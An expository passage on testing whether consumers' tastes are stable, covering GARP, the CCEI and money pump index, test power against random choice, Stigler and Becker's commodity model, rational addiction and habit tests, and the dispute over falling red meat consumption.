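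Echenique also constructs a case with four goods in which the chooser with less stable tastes has the higher CCEI. One chooser splits its budget equally between goods 1 and 2, then equally between goods 3 and 4. The other splits its budget 90–10 between the same pairs. He measures instability by the distance between the budget shares before and after, which is 1 for the first chooser and about 1.28 for the second. Their CCEIs are about 0.42 and 0.48. This measure of instability is disputable because both choosers moved their entire budget to new goods, and Echenique accepts that the choice of measure is arbitrary. The case of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on it. As an alternative, he sketches a method that measures instability directly by giving each purchase its own utility function and finding the set of functions that differ least from one another.

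A low CCEI does not necessarily come from unstable tastes. Dziewulski and colleagues describe an interpretation in which the chooser has one utility but can't tell similar bundles apart.

### When the CCEI is 1 but GARP fails

Suppose a chooser buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) for 10, and then (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) for 8. The second bundle would have cost 7 in the first period, so the chooser strictly preferred (2, 4). The first bundle would have cost exactly 8 in the second period, so (3, 2) is revealed preferred to (2, 4). These preferences form a cycle with a strict link, so GARP fails. But any e below 1 removes the second comparison, because 8 is more than 8e. This eliminates the violation, so the CCEI is 1.

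The money pump index for the same purchases is 3/18, about 0.17. The gap can be much larger. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which the CCEI is 1 while the money pump index comes as close to 1 as one likes.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that such cases have probability zero if prices are drawn from continuous distributions, incomes don't depend on prices, and each choice depends only on its own budget. Under these conditions, a CCEI of 1 is, for practical purposes, equivalent to passing GARP. The money pump index avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when GARP fails, but a small change in spending can make it jump. If the chooser above had spent 7.99 in the second period, (2, 4) would have been just unaffordable, and the index would have dropped from about 0.17 to 0.

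### Which shifts two budgets can catch

None of these measures helps if a taste change causes no violation. It is easiest to see how often this happens with a Cobb–Douglas chooser, who always spends a fixed share of income on each good, as in the base example.

Let the chooser spend a share a of its income on the first good at prices (1, 2), and then a share b at prices (2, 1). Income is 10 both times. The first bundle is (10a, 5 − 5a), and at period 2 prices it would cost 5 + 15a. The second bundle is (5b, 10 − 10b), and at period 1 prices it would cost 20 − 15b. A violation requires each bundle to have been affordable when the chooser bought the other:

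- 5 + 15a ≤ 10, which means a ≤ 1/3
- 20 − 15b ≤ 10, which means b ≥ 2/3

At least one of the two must be strict.

| Shift in share | Income in period 2 | Cost of first bundle in period 2 | Cost of second bundle in period 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | Caught |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 11 | 11 | Missed |
| 0.8 to 0.2 | 10 | 17 | 17 | Missed |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 30 | 8 | 24 | Missed |

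The first and third shifts are equally large but go in opposite directions. In the third row, the chooser buys (8, 1) and then (1, 8). The first good became more expensive between the two purchases and the second became cheaper, so a chooser with stable tastes might well have switched too. Someone who always maximizes the utility function x₁^(2/3) + x₂^(2/3) would make exactly these two purchases.

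No income in period 2 would let the test detect this shift. If that income is m, the first bundle is affordable in period 2 only if m is at least 17, and the second bundle is affordable in period 1 only if m is at most about 5.9. A violation requires both. The test also can't detect any other fall in the share at these prices. If the prices had come in the opposite order, it could have detected falls but not rises.

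In the last row, the chooser's income has tripled. The chooser buys (12, 6), which was unaffordable in period 1, so the period 1 choice doesn't reveal a preference for (2, 4) over (12, 6). Every bundle that was affordable in period 1 is affordable in period 2 with money to spare, so no pair of choices that use up both budgets could fail the test. Blundell (2017), in *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference*, calls a budget of this kind uninformative. The shift from 0.2 to 0.8 causes a violation only if the second income is between 8 and 12.5.

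This matters for long spending records, because incomes often grow by more than relative prices change. Echenique and colleagues give this as one reason for using supermarket data, where prices vary a lot compared with total spending.

### Power against random choice

To measure how demanding a set of budgets is without assuming Cobb–Douglas tastes, an economist needs some other behaviour as a benchmark. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual benchmark to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used this idea to measure the test's power. He simulated many choosers who pick points uniformly at random on each budget line and counted how many violate GARP.

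When both budgets have incomes of 10, the chance of a violation can be calculated without simulation. A random chooser's shares a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that a is at most 1/3 is 1/3, and so is the chance that b is at least 2/3. A violation requires both, so its chance is 1/9. Eight in nine random choosers therefore pass the test, and all of them pass when the second income is 30.

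Better-designed budgets can detect random choice more reliably. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an experiment with a language model and human subjects, used budgets on which 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, write that when data pass, it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They use a measure from Reinhard Selten called predictive success, which is the share of actual choosers who pass minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. On the two budgets above, 8/9 of possible choices pass, so predictive success is only about 0.11 even if everyone passes. If everyone passed on a design that 99.9% of random choosers fail, it would be 0.999. A negative score means people pass less often than random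 choosers do.

Adding goods makes the test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that relative prices keep varying and never become extreme. Any cycle that violates GARP must include a bundle that was also affordable in another period, when goods were on average more expensive relative to the budget than when the chooser bought it. Such a bundle must be concentrated on the goods that were cheap in that other period. Someone choosing at random among many goods rarely buys such a bundle, because random choices usually spread spending thinly.

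Even a modest number of goods makes the test easy to pass. In Crawford and Tian's simulations, with price variation matched to American grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers pass once there are nine goods and ten purchases. With fifty purchases, 95% pass once there are twenty goods. Crawford and Tian can recover power by assuming that the goods fall into separate groups, so that preferences within one group don't depend on what the chooser buys from the others. With 24 goods and ten purchases, dividing the goods into six groups of four cuts the share of possible choices that pass from nearly 100% to at most 7%. But this tests a stricter hypothesis, so a chooser with stable tastes could fail because the grouping was wrong.

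A test's power against a taste change can vary while its power against random choice stays the same. Reversing the order of the two price lists leaves the random chooser's chance of failing at 1/9, but it determines whether the test catches a shift from 0.2 to 0.8 or one from 0.8 to 0.2. Echenique makes the same point with a three-good example, in which a chooser who changes from one fixed taste to another has a CCEI of about 0.2 under one pair of price lists and no violation under another. Random choosers fail equally often under both pairs, because the second is the first with the goods relabelled. An analyst who wants to detect a particular change of taste should therefore simulate that change on the actual budgets.

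Two other approaches depend less on uniform randomness. Some researchers draw the simulated choices from those that participants actually made. Another measure, the Afriat Power Index, applies to data that pass the test. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* describes it as the smallest adjustment of the budgets that would induce a violation. In the Cobb–Douglas example, the shift from 0.4 to 0.6 would cause a violation only if both budgets in the comparisons were a little over 10% larger. For the shift from 0.8 to 0.2, they would have to be more than 70% larger. The second shift is therefore much further from causing a violation, although it is three times as large as the first.

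### Why a threshold of 0.95 can mislead

Real data often contain small violations, so many researchers treat a CCEI above some threshold as good enough. Varian suggested 0.95, by analogy with statistical significance. According to Echenique, Varian admitted that he chose it for "sentimental reasons".

A CCEI threshold takes no account of the budgets. On the two budgets with incomes of 10, a violation brings the CCEI below 0.95 only if a is below 0.3 and b is above 0.7. This happens for 9% of random choosers, and the other 91% reach the threshold. The average CCEI across all random choosers is about 0.98, so a score of 0.98 on these budgets is no evidence that a chooser has a stable utility, or any utility at all. Some real changes of taste also pass the threshold. A shift from 0.32 to 0.68 violates GARP, but its CCEI is 0.98.

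The same problem affects comparisons between people or periods. Shoppers in grocery data face different budgets, so the test has more power for some than for others. To account for this, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports a power-adjusted CCEI alongside the ordinary one. A rise in a chooser's CCEI from one year to the next may mean that the choices became more consistent, or only that the budgets crossed less often.

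One remedy is to replace the fixed threshold with a statistical one. Echenique mentions a test by Cherchye, Demuynck, De Rock and Lanier that rejects the hypothesis of random behaviour if the CCEI is high enough. Echenique and colleagues instead start from the hypothesis that the chooser is rational and the recorded prices contain errors. They assume that extra money is equally valuable to the chooser at every purchase, so all the λ's in the Afriat inequalities are equal. Adding up the inequalities around a cycle then shows that the imaginary trader can't make a profit at the true prices, so under this hypothesis any profit at the recorded prices must come from the errors.

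In the base example, the trader's profit is 4. If the errors in the prices are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the profit from errors alone has a standard deviation of 4σ. At the usual 5% level, errors could plausibly explain a profit of 4 only if σ is at least about 0.61, which is large when the prices are only 1 and 2. The test tends to reject too rarely. Its assumption about the value of money is also hard to defend when income has changed a lot between periods.

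### Choosing incomes to expose a taste change

An experimenter can make the test much sharper by choosing the incomes. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003), in *Nonparametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, developed a method called the sequential maximum power path, which sets each period's income so that the chooser can just afford the previous period's bundle.

Suppose a Cobb–Douglas consumer's share of spending on the first good rises from 0.4 to 0.75, and prices again change from (1, 2) to (2, 1). In period 1 the consumer spends 10 on the bundle (4, 3), which would cost 11 at period 2 prices.

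| Income in period 2 | Bundle bought in period 2 | Could it have bought (4, 3) for 11? | Cost of the new bundle in period 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3.75, 2.5) | No | 8.75 | Missed |
| 11 | (4.125, 2.75) | Yes, exactly | 9.625 | Caught |

With an income of 10, the chooser's purchases show that it preferred (4, 3) to the new bundle in period 1, but they don't show the opposite preference in period 2. With an income of 11, the chooser can afford (4, 3) in period 2 but buys the new bundle instead. The two choices then conflict, because the new bundle would have cost less than 10 in period 1, when the chooser bought (4, 3).

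An income a little above 11 would also expose the change, but one above about 11.43 would not, because the chooser would then buy a bundle that it couldn't have afforded in period 1. If the experimenter doesn't know b, 11 is the best choice because it exposes the change whenever any second income would. A lower income would make (4, 3) unaffordable, and a higher one would only make the new bundle larger and more expensive at the old prices.

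The argument extends to longer sequences, provided that the chooser never buys less of a good because its budget has grown. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the one before it, so the final bundle is indirectly revealed preferred to the first. The last step is to check whether the final bundle would have cost less in the first period than the chooser spent then. Blundell shows more generally that if a sequence of purchases violates the revealed preference conditions at some set of incomes, the maximum power path for that sequence also violates them. This result applies to a chain whose order is given. The working-paper version, *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, says that the path maximizes power for a given preference ordering, and reports simulations in which the tests had considerable power against some alternatives but not others.

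The method can't detect the shift from 0.4 to 0.6 at these prices. With an income of 11, the chooser would buy (3.3, 4.4), which would have cost 12.1 in period 1. The chooser went from buying more of the first good than the second to buying less, but the first good's relative price had quadrupled, so someone whose tastes hadn't changed could have made the same switch.

A smaller price change does expose the shift in taste. If prices go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the relative price only doubles. With an income of 10, the chooser first buys (4, 6), which would cost 14 in period 2. With an income of 14 in period 2, it buys (4.2, 5.6), which would have cost only 9.8 in period 1, so GARP fails. For a Cobb–Douglas chooser with two goods, the price path reveals a shift exactly when the chooser buys more of one good relative to the other even though its relative price has risen. Large price changes can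 therefore hide taste changes that small ones would reveal at suitable incomes.

On this path, the shift from 0.4 to 0.75 violates GARP but has a CCEI of 1. Every link in the chain except the last is an exact tie, so any e below 1 breaks the cycle. This doesn't contradict the result Andrews proved, because the incomes now depend on prices and on earlier choices. The money pump index is positive but small, at 0.375/21, or less than 2%. On a path like this, the result to report is the GARP check itself.

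Researchers who use household surveys can't set anyone's income. But households surveyed at the same time and place face the same prices with different incomes, so researchers can estimate curves that show how purchases vary with income at each set of prices. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, explain that researchers can mimic the experiment by using these curves to estimate what a household would have bought at the income the path requires. A rejection may reflect errors in the estimated curves, so Blundell, Browning and Crawford allow for sampling error before treating it as a change in tastes.

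The path is also less reliable with many goods and large price differences. In Crawford and Tian's simulation with ten goods and twenty purchases, 97% of random choosers passed the test when the budgets followed the path, compared with 77% when the budgets were drawn at random. One extreme price list can push the next budget so far outwards or inwards that it hardly crosses the others. Crawford and Tian recommend the method for settings in which prices vary little or the experimenter can put the budgets in a careful order.

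## Can behaviour change while tastes stay the same?

When a pooled test fails although each period passes on its own, the obvious explanation is that the chooser's tastes changed, but Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should look for another. Economists usually took the Latin maxim, "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker proposed instead that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", so there is no more reason to argue about them than about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

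Stigler and Becker think that economists learn more by assuming that tastes are stable. When behaviour changes, they then have to keep searching for a change in prices or incomes, rather than attributing it to tastes and leaving the rest to psychologists. Stigler and Becker concede that they can't prove their thesis directly, because it is a claim about the world rather than about logic, and that anyone can list behaviour it doesn't yet explain. So they argue by example, taking behaviour that seems to require changing tastes (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) and explaining it with stable ones.

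Stigler and Becker claim both that tastes are constant over time and that they are the same for everyone. Tyler Cowen's 1989 critique questions both claims in its title, *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?* A pooled test on one person's choices bears only on whether tastes are constant.

### Commodities and shadow prices

In Stigler and Becker's model, people combine the goods they buy with their own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as a good meal or the enjoyment of music. They get utility from these commodities, not directly from the goods. The utility function is U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is the amount of one commodity. A production function determines how much of each commodity a household gets from its market goods, time, human capital (skills and training) and other inputs.

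Each of these commodities has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. They have no market price because nobody sells them. Suppose a meal takes ingredients worth 6 and half an hour from a cook who could otherwise earn 20 an hour. Its shadow price is 16. If the cook learns to make it in fifteen minutes, the shadow price falls to 11, although shop prices have not changed. The cook may now buy more ingredients and fewer restaurant meals with the same utility function.

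Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. If an advertisement convinces people that a product gives them more of some commodity, such as prestige, the commodity seems cheaper to them and they may buy more of the product. The belief doesn't have to be true, so a customer fooled by a false advertisement still counts as someone with unchanged tastes who responded to a lower price.

### Music and heroin

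The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the taste stays the same and the listener becomes more skilled. Music appreciation takes listening time and musical skill, and skill grows with past listening. Its shadow price at any age is

w/MP − A,

where w is the hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation from another hour of listening, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building skill. As skill grows, MP rises and the shadow price tends to fall, so the listener consumes more appreciation.

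Whether the listener also spends more hours on music depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption rises when the price falls by 1%. If we ignore A, doubling the listener's skill halves the shadow price. With an elasticity of 2, appreciation then quadruples, and because each hour yields twice as much as before, listening time doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, appreciation rises by only about 41%, so listening time falls by about 29%.

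By contrast, each use of heroin reduces the user's capacity to produce more of the commodity, euphoria, so A is now a cost added to the shadow price. If this capacity falls to a quarter of its original level, the shadow price quadruples (again ignoring A). With an elasticity of 0.5, euphoria falls by half. But each dose now produces only a quarter as much, so heroin use doubles. The user's utility function is the same and the user is getting less euphoria, but an observer who saw the rising purchases might conclude that the taste for heroin had grown.

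Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand is the cause of heroin addiction rather than its result. If they are right, a tax or a crackdown on dealers should reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good relatively little, and the use of a beneficially addictive one a lot.

The model can also explain why behaviour sometimes stays the same. Finding the cheapest supplier takes effort, so a shopper may sensibly keep returning to the same supplier. In Stigler and Becker's approximation, the best number of purchases between searches is √(2C/δp), where C is the cost of a search, p is the price the shopper finds, and δ is the rate at which that price drifts upwards with each purchase. If a search costs four times as much as the good and δ is 2%, the shopper should search only once every 20 purchases. A late switch to a cheaper supplier is therefore not evidence that tastes changed on that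 date.

### A stable utility that fails GARP

The two purchases in the base example fail the pooled test because no single utility over the two goods can explain them, even though a single utility over commodities can.

Suppose the first commodity, Z₁, is the quantity of the first good multiplied by the chooser's skill in using it, and the second, Z₂, is the quantity of the second good. The chooser always maximizes Z₁^(2/3) + Z₂^(2/3), while skill rises from 1/4 to 4.

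| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Skill with the first good | 1/4 | 4 |
| Shadow prices of the commodities | (4, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| Goods bought | (2, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Commodities produced | (0.5, 4) | (16, 2) |

The market price of the first good doubled, but the shadow price of the first commodity fell from 4 to 0.5. In period 1 the chooser could have afforded the goods (4, 2), but with so little skill it would have turned them into only the commodities (1, 2). The commodities it produced in period 2 would have cost 68 at period 1 shadow prices, more than its income of 10. GARP therefore holds for commodities at shadow prices and fails for goods at market prices.

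Skill works here like an unrecorded price, and missing prices can always be filled in so that the data pass the test. More than one set of values may work. For example, a chooser with the utility −1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂ has inelastic demand and would make the same two purchases if their skill fell from 8 to 1/8. The same test failure is therefore consistent with a music lover whose skill grew, a heroin user whose capacity shrank, or a Cobb–Douglas chooser whose tastes changed.

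Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, point out that an individual's demand for market goods may shift because shadow prices or household technology change, even if preferences are constant. A GARP violation is therefore evidence of a taste change only if one assumes that shadow prices and household technology stayed the same.

### When past purchases affect present ones

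In the music and heroin cases, the chooser's own past consumption changes the state. The GARP test excludes such effects because it assumes separability over time, meaning that the ranking of today's bundles doesn't depend on what the chooser consumes in other periods. Samuelson doubted this assumption in 1952, remarking that yesterday's wine and tomorrow's could be expected to affect today's trade-off between wine and milk.

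Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, relax the assumption that utility is separable over time while keeping preferences stable. Utility at each moment depends on an addictive good c, other consumption y, and a stock S of "consumption capital" built up by past use of c. In the simplest version, S grows by the amount of c consumed and depreciates at rate δ. Utility is not separable over time in c and y alone, but it is once S is included, because S captures all the effects of past consumption on current utility.

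By their definition, a person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads to consuming more later. A larger stock must therefore make the good more attractive at the margin. That isn't enough by itself, because a forward-looking user of a harmful good also sees that its full price, which includes future harm, rises with the stock. In a version with quadratic utility, the first effect wins when

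(ρ + 2δ)·α_cS > −α_SS.

Here ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, α_cS measures how much the stock raises the marginal value of consumption, and −α_SS measures how quickly the marginal damage from the stock increases. A larger ρ makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions. If the two sides are equal, past consumption has no effect on present consumption, and the person behaves exactly as if preferences were separable, even though they aren't.

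If the stock of past consumption has a strong enough effect, people move from moderate consumption towards either abstention or heavy use. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why relatively few people smoke just a little and why addicts quit abruptly. Their model also implies that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

### Can habits be tested without knowing the utility function?

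Adding a hidden stock might seem to make the theory impossible to refute. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, shows that it doesn't have to. In the simplest version of his model, utility depends on current consumption and on the previous period's consumption of one habit-forming good. Each purchase of that good then matters twice, and its two effects must add up to its price:

market price = value of consuming it now + value next period of having consumed it.

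Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs 5 and smoking it does harm worth 2 next quarter, with all values discounted to the same date. A smoker who takes this harm into account buys packs only until the immediate benefit of the last one is worth 7, since 7 − 2 = 5.

Neither value appears in the records, so the test checks whether, for a given discount rate, any values satisfy both this equation and a set of Afriat-style inequalities. This is a linear programming problem, which a computer solves for a range of discount rates. If no values work at any rate in the range, the data are inconsistent with the model over that range. Data that satisfy either this model or GARP can still violate the other.

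The model has to limit how many past periods can affect utility. Crawford notes that once there are as many lags as observations, no data can refute the model. He also cites a 2004 proof by Felix Kubler that without some such structure, models in which consumption in different periods interacts are not testable.

Crawford tested 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each followed for up to eight quarters. Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, derived a similar test for the Becker–Murphy stock and ran it on the 671 households in the same survey that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. Both studies included the life-cycle model, in which utility is separable over time and a household with perfect foresight spreads its spending optimally across periods. The table compares the share of households that passed with the share of random choosers that would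 pass.

| Model | Households passing (Crawford) | Random choosers passing | Households passing (Demuynck and Verriest) | Random choosers passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97.2% | 96.1% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Life-cycle | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Habit, one lag | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 22.6% |
| Habit, two lags | 91.3% | 79.8% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Habit, stock | – | – | 52.6% | 37.6% |

GARP has the highest pass rate in Crawford's sample, but random choosers pass almost as often, so the result is very weak evidence on whether these households' tastes were stable. The one-lag model explains a much larger share of households than the life-cycle model, but shows almost no improvement when random choice is the benchmark. The two-lag model does better than random choice in one sample and slightly worse in the other. The stock model has the largest margin over random choice, at 15 percentage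 points. This is some evidence for habits, but the model leaves nearly half the households unexplained.

Those failures don't have to come from changing tastes either. The models assume that households can borrow freely at a published interest rate. When Demuynck and Verriest allowed for limits on borrowing, the pass rate rose from 26% to 74% for the one-lag model and from 53% to 87% for the stock model, although random choices also passed much more often. Crawford kept the assumption of free borrowing and calculated how much the interest rate each failing household paid would have to differ from the published one for the household to pass. For half of them, a difference of about half a percentage point was enough.

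### Can consumption capital explain anything?

Critics object that Stigler and Becker make tastes constant by definition. In ordinary speech, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year has changed tastes. An article in Mises Daily argues that they define such changes "out of existence" by calling them changes in consumption capital, and that the supposedly constant tastes are never visible.

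A small calculation supports the charge. In the original example of a taste change, a Cobb–Douglas chooser's spending share on the first good rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The same choices can come from a fixed utility Z₁·Z₂, where the commodities are Z₁ = x₁^k and Z₂ = x₂, and k is the chooser's skill. Maximizing x₁^k · x₂ means spending a share k/(k + 1) on the first good, so if k rises from 1/4 to 4, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at any prices. The choices are the same as in the original example, but the change is now called a change in skill instead of a change in taste.

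Stigler and Becker have a partial answer. They call their own hypothesis "trivial", since it merely recommends using standard economic logic as widely as possible. They object that explanations based on changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on prices and incomes must obey the laws of demand. But their approach has this advantage only if the economist restricts how skill works and where it comes from. Their predictions about taxes on addictive goods depend on such restrictions and so could turn out false, unlike the general claim that some unseen capital must have changed.

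Another objection concerns what counts as a taste. People choose between actions partly because of what they believe, so a preference can change when a belief does. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three accounts of how preferences change. In the first, only the person's information changes. The second also allows changes in prior beliefs, held before the new information arrives, and the third adds changes in fundamental desires.

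A patient might switch medicines because they read a new trial, came to distrust new drugs in general, or started to care more about side effects than about living longer. Only the last is a taste change in the sense used here, but all three could produce the same pharmacy records. Stable tastes can easily explain the first case, but they have trouble explaining the third unless the new desire is redescribed as something else.

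Dietrich and List (2011) point out that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change, because they fix a rational agent's fundamental preferences from the start. They propose a model in which preferences can change without new information. If that is possible, stable tastes are an assumption of the standard theory rather than a consequence of rationality.

### When the two explanations predict different choices

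If the state can take any value in each period and affect utility in any way, "same utility, new state" and "new utility" describe the same thing. An economist can write any series of utility functions, one per period, as a single function of the bundle and the date. The two explanations can make different predictions only if the economist restricts the values the state can take or how it affects utility.

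One option is to limit how the state can affect production. Suppose skill only multiplies the quantity of the first good, as in the table of goods and commodities. More skill then affects the chooser's spending in the same way as a lower price for that good. If a laboratory session with many budgets shows that the chooser always spends 20% on the first good, whatever its price, then more skill can't raise that share. If the share were 80% in the next session, something else would have to explain it, such as a taste change. This conclusion depends on the range of prices tested and on the assumption about skill, since the x₁^k version would easily explain the new share.

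Another way to limit the state is to measure it or calculate it from recorded choices. In the stock model, Demuynck and Verriest fix the depreciation rate and the initial stock, then compute each quarter's stock from past tobacco purchases. They can't observe the initial stock, so they estimate it from early purchases and try a few nearby values. They therefore can't make the stock jump in a particular quarter just to explain that quarter's purchases. The stock also declines if the person stops smoking. A former smoker whose stock has returned to an earlier level should make the same choices as before at the same prices and income, other things being equal. If the person's utility function had changed instead, there would be no particular reason to expect the earlier choices to return, although tastes could change back too.

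The theory of forward-looking addiction also predicts that smokers who expect cigarettes to become more expensive will cut down today, because smoking now would make it harder to smoke less later. Smokers who ignore the future, or whose taste for cigarettes drifts, have no such reason to cut down. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* derives demand equations for these competing views and estimates them using an American health survey. The results favour forward-looking addiction.

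Such evidence is weaker than it looks. Demuynck and Verriest report that Auld and Grootendorst found in 2004 that the usual tests tend to falsely support rational addiction when applied to national data in which each year resembles the last. For example, the tests made milk appear more addictive than cigarettes.

Even when a model with a state fits the choices, it may not be possible to tell from them what the state is. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) compare a habit model, in which past consumption affects present utility, with an anticipation model, in which future consumption does. They prove that without assumptions about the form of the utility function, any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one model also fits the other.

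Tastes can also change without the change showing in behaviour. Selden and Wei (2016), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a person whose tastes change over time never revises the original plan. A single unchanging utility then also represents the plan, so the person's choices look exactly like those of someone whose tastes never changed.

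## What have economists found when testing preference stability across periods?

Economists usually test for a change in tastes in one of two ways. A parametric test assumes a formula for demand, estimates its coefficients from the data and checks whether they shift at some date. A nonparametric test, such as the pooled GARP check, assumes no formula. The two can give different results on the same data, as they did in a long dispute over why people were eating less red meat.

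### How a wrong formula can look like a taste change

In a parametric test, as Chalfant and Alston describe it, the economist chooses a functional form and estimates it. Signs of a taste change are coefficients that differ between early and late years, a trend that prices and spending can't explain, or prediction errors that follow a pattern. All of these can also appear when tastes are stable but the functional form is wrong.

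One popular formula, the almost ideal demand system, makes each good's share of spending a linear function of the logarithms of prices and real spending. Suppose a shopper divides a budget between beef and chicken and always maximizes x₁^(2/3) + x₂^(2/3). If r is the price of beef divided by the price of chicken, this shopper spends a share 1/(1 + r²) on beef. In the early years r rises from 1 to 1.25, and later the price of chicken falls far. A straight line in the logarithm of r fits the early purchases almost perfectly.

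| Price of beef relative to chicken | Actual share spent on beef | Share predicted from the early years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | 10% | −4% |

The shopper buys more beef than the formula predicts, so a break test would indicate a shift in taste towards beef, although the utility function never changed. The same purchases pass GARP at any prices.

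### The dispute over red meat

In the 1980s, people in the United States and Australia ate less beef and more chicken than before. Many in the meat industry blamed health worries, and used this to justify advertising and new grading systems. If tastes had not changed, the industry might have done better to spend the money on cutting production costs. Chalfant and Alston pointed out that in both countries chicken had become cheaper in real terms and beef more expensive. The health explanation also fitted pork badly. A general move away from red meat should have affected pork similarly in both countries, but pork consumption per person rose in Australia and stayed roughly constant in the United States.

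They checked revealed preference on national consumption per person.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1967–1984, quarterly | 1947–1983, yearly |
| Meats | beef, chicken, lamb, mutton, pork | beef, poultry, pork, fish |
| Conflicting pairs | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs in which the later bundle was affordable at the earlier date | 1,088 of 2,556 | 73 of 666 |

The last row shows how often the test could have found a conflict. Two purchases can contradict each other only if the later bundle was affordable at the earlier date, which was true of just 11% of pairs in the American data. Real spending on meat rose by more than 40% between 1951 and 1976, so most later bundles were unaffordable earlier. The American data's passing the test is therefore weak evidence of stable tastes. The Australian figure is 43%, which makes that result more informative. Chalfant and Alston also scaled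 the quantities down to remove the growth in spending, assuming that purchases of every meat grow in proportion to spending. They still found no sign of a taste change.

The two Australian conflicts were tiny. In one, the bundle from the second quarter of 1972 would have cost 0.007% less than consumers spent in the third quarter of 1971, and the 1971 bundle would have cost 0.08% less than they spent in the 1972 quarter. Chalfant and Alston could remove both conflicts by lowering one mutton figure by 1% and raising another by about 6%. Recording errors are a plausible explanation, because mutton was a small and shrinking part of the meat budget and its price in later quarters was estimated from the price of lamb.

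The small size of the conflicts doesn't show that tastes hardly changed, because even a large change in tastes can produce only a small conflict when prices barely move. *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, Alston and Chalfant's 1992 follow-up, illustrates this with an example adapted from Gross. A consumer with $10,000 switches from spending 10% of it on the first of two goods to spending 90%, while prices move from $99 and $101 to $100 each. Each bundle would have cost about $9,920 at the other period's prices, so the violation is below 1%. Both Australian conflicts disappear when mutton is left out or combined with lamb, which is better evidence against a move away from beef.

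In a paper that circulated before its publication in 1993, Sakong and Hayes objected that a utility function can fit the data and still be implausible. For example, it might imply that people buy less beef whenever they spend more on meat. According to Alston and Chalfant, Sakong and Hayes ruled this out by requiring that purchases of each meat never fall as spending rises. They then used linear programming to find the smallest taste changes that would reconcile the data with this requirement.

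American purchases of beef, pork and chicken from 1971 to 1984 satisfied GARP but failed once Sakong and Hayes added the requirement. The taste changes needed to explain beef purchases were mostly away from beef, and were about as large as those Moschini and Meilke had estimated in 1989 with an almost ideal demand system. Sakong and Hayes acknowledged that a growing undercount of beef, perhaps because of changes in how butchers trimmed it, could have produced the same pattern.

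Alston and Chalfant applied the method to 48 quarters of Australian data, from 1977 to 1988. They tried two assumptions about the expenditure elasticity, the percentage by which purchases of a meat rise when total meat spending rises by 1%.

| | Average quarterly consumption per person | Total taste shift if every elasticity is 1 | Total taste shift if elasticities lie between 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
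| Beef | 11.28 kg | +0.57 kg | +0.58 kg |
| Chicken | 5.10 kg | −0.97 kg | −1.07 kg |
| Lamb | 3.91 kg | −1.35 kg | −0.12 kg |

The implied shift was towards beef and away from chicken, the opposite of what the health explanation predicts. It also depended on a few unusual quarters. With every elasticity set to 1, the third quarter of 1983 alone required a shift of 1.25 kg towards beef, and without that quarter the total for beef would have been negative. Alston and Chalfant suspected measurement errors and seasonal buying, and doubted that any of the totals would be statistically significant.

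The American evidence for a taste change depends on an assumption about how purchases change when spending rises. This is much weaker than assuming a complete demand formula, and it is probably reasonable for beef. The Australian data don't support a taste change even with such an assumption.

Both sides also had to treat the national average as if one consumer had chosen it. A change in the age mix or income distribution can alter the average without altering anyone's tastes, and opposite changes in different people's tastes can cancel out. Both sides also treated meat as a separate group of goods, an assumption Demuynck and Hjertstrand call weak separability. The Australian data left out fish, so the assumption fails if people's choice between beef and chicken depends on how much fish they eat.

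### Supermarket shoppers

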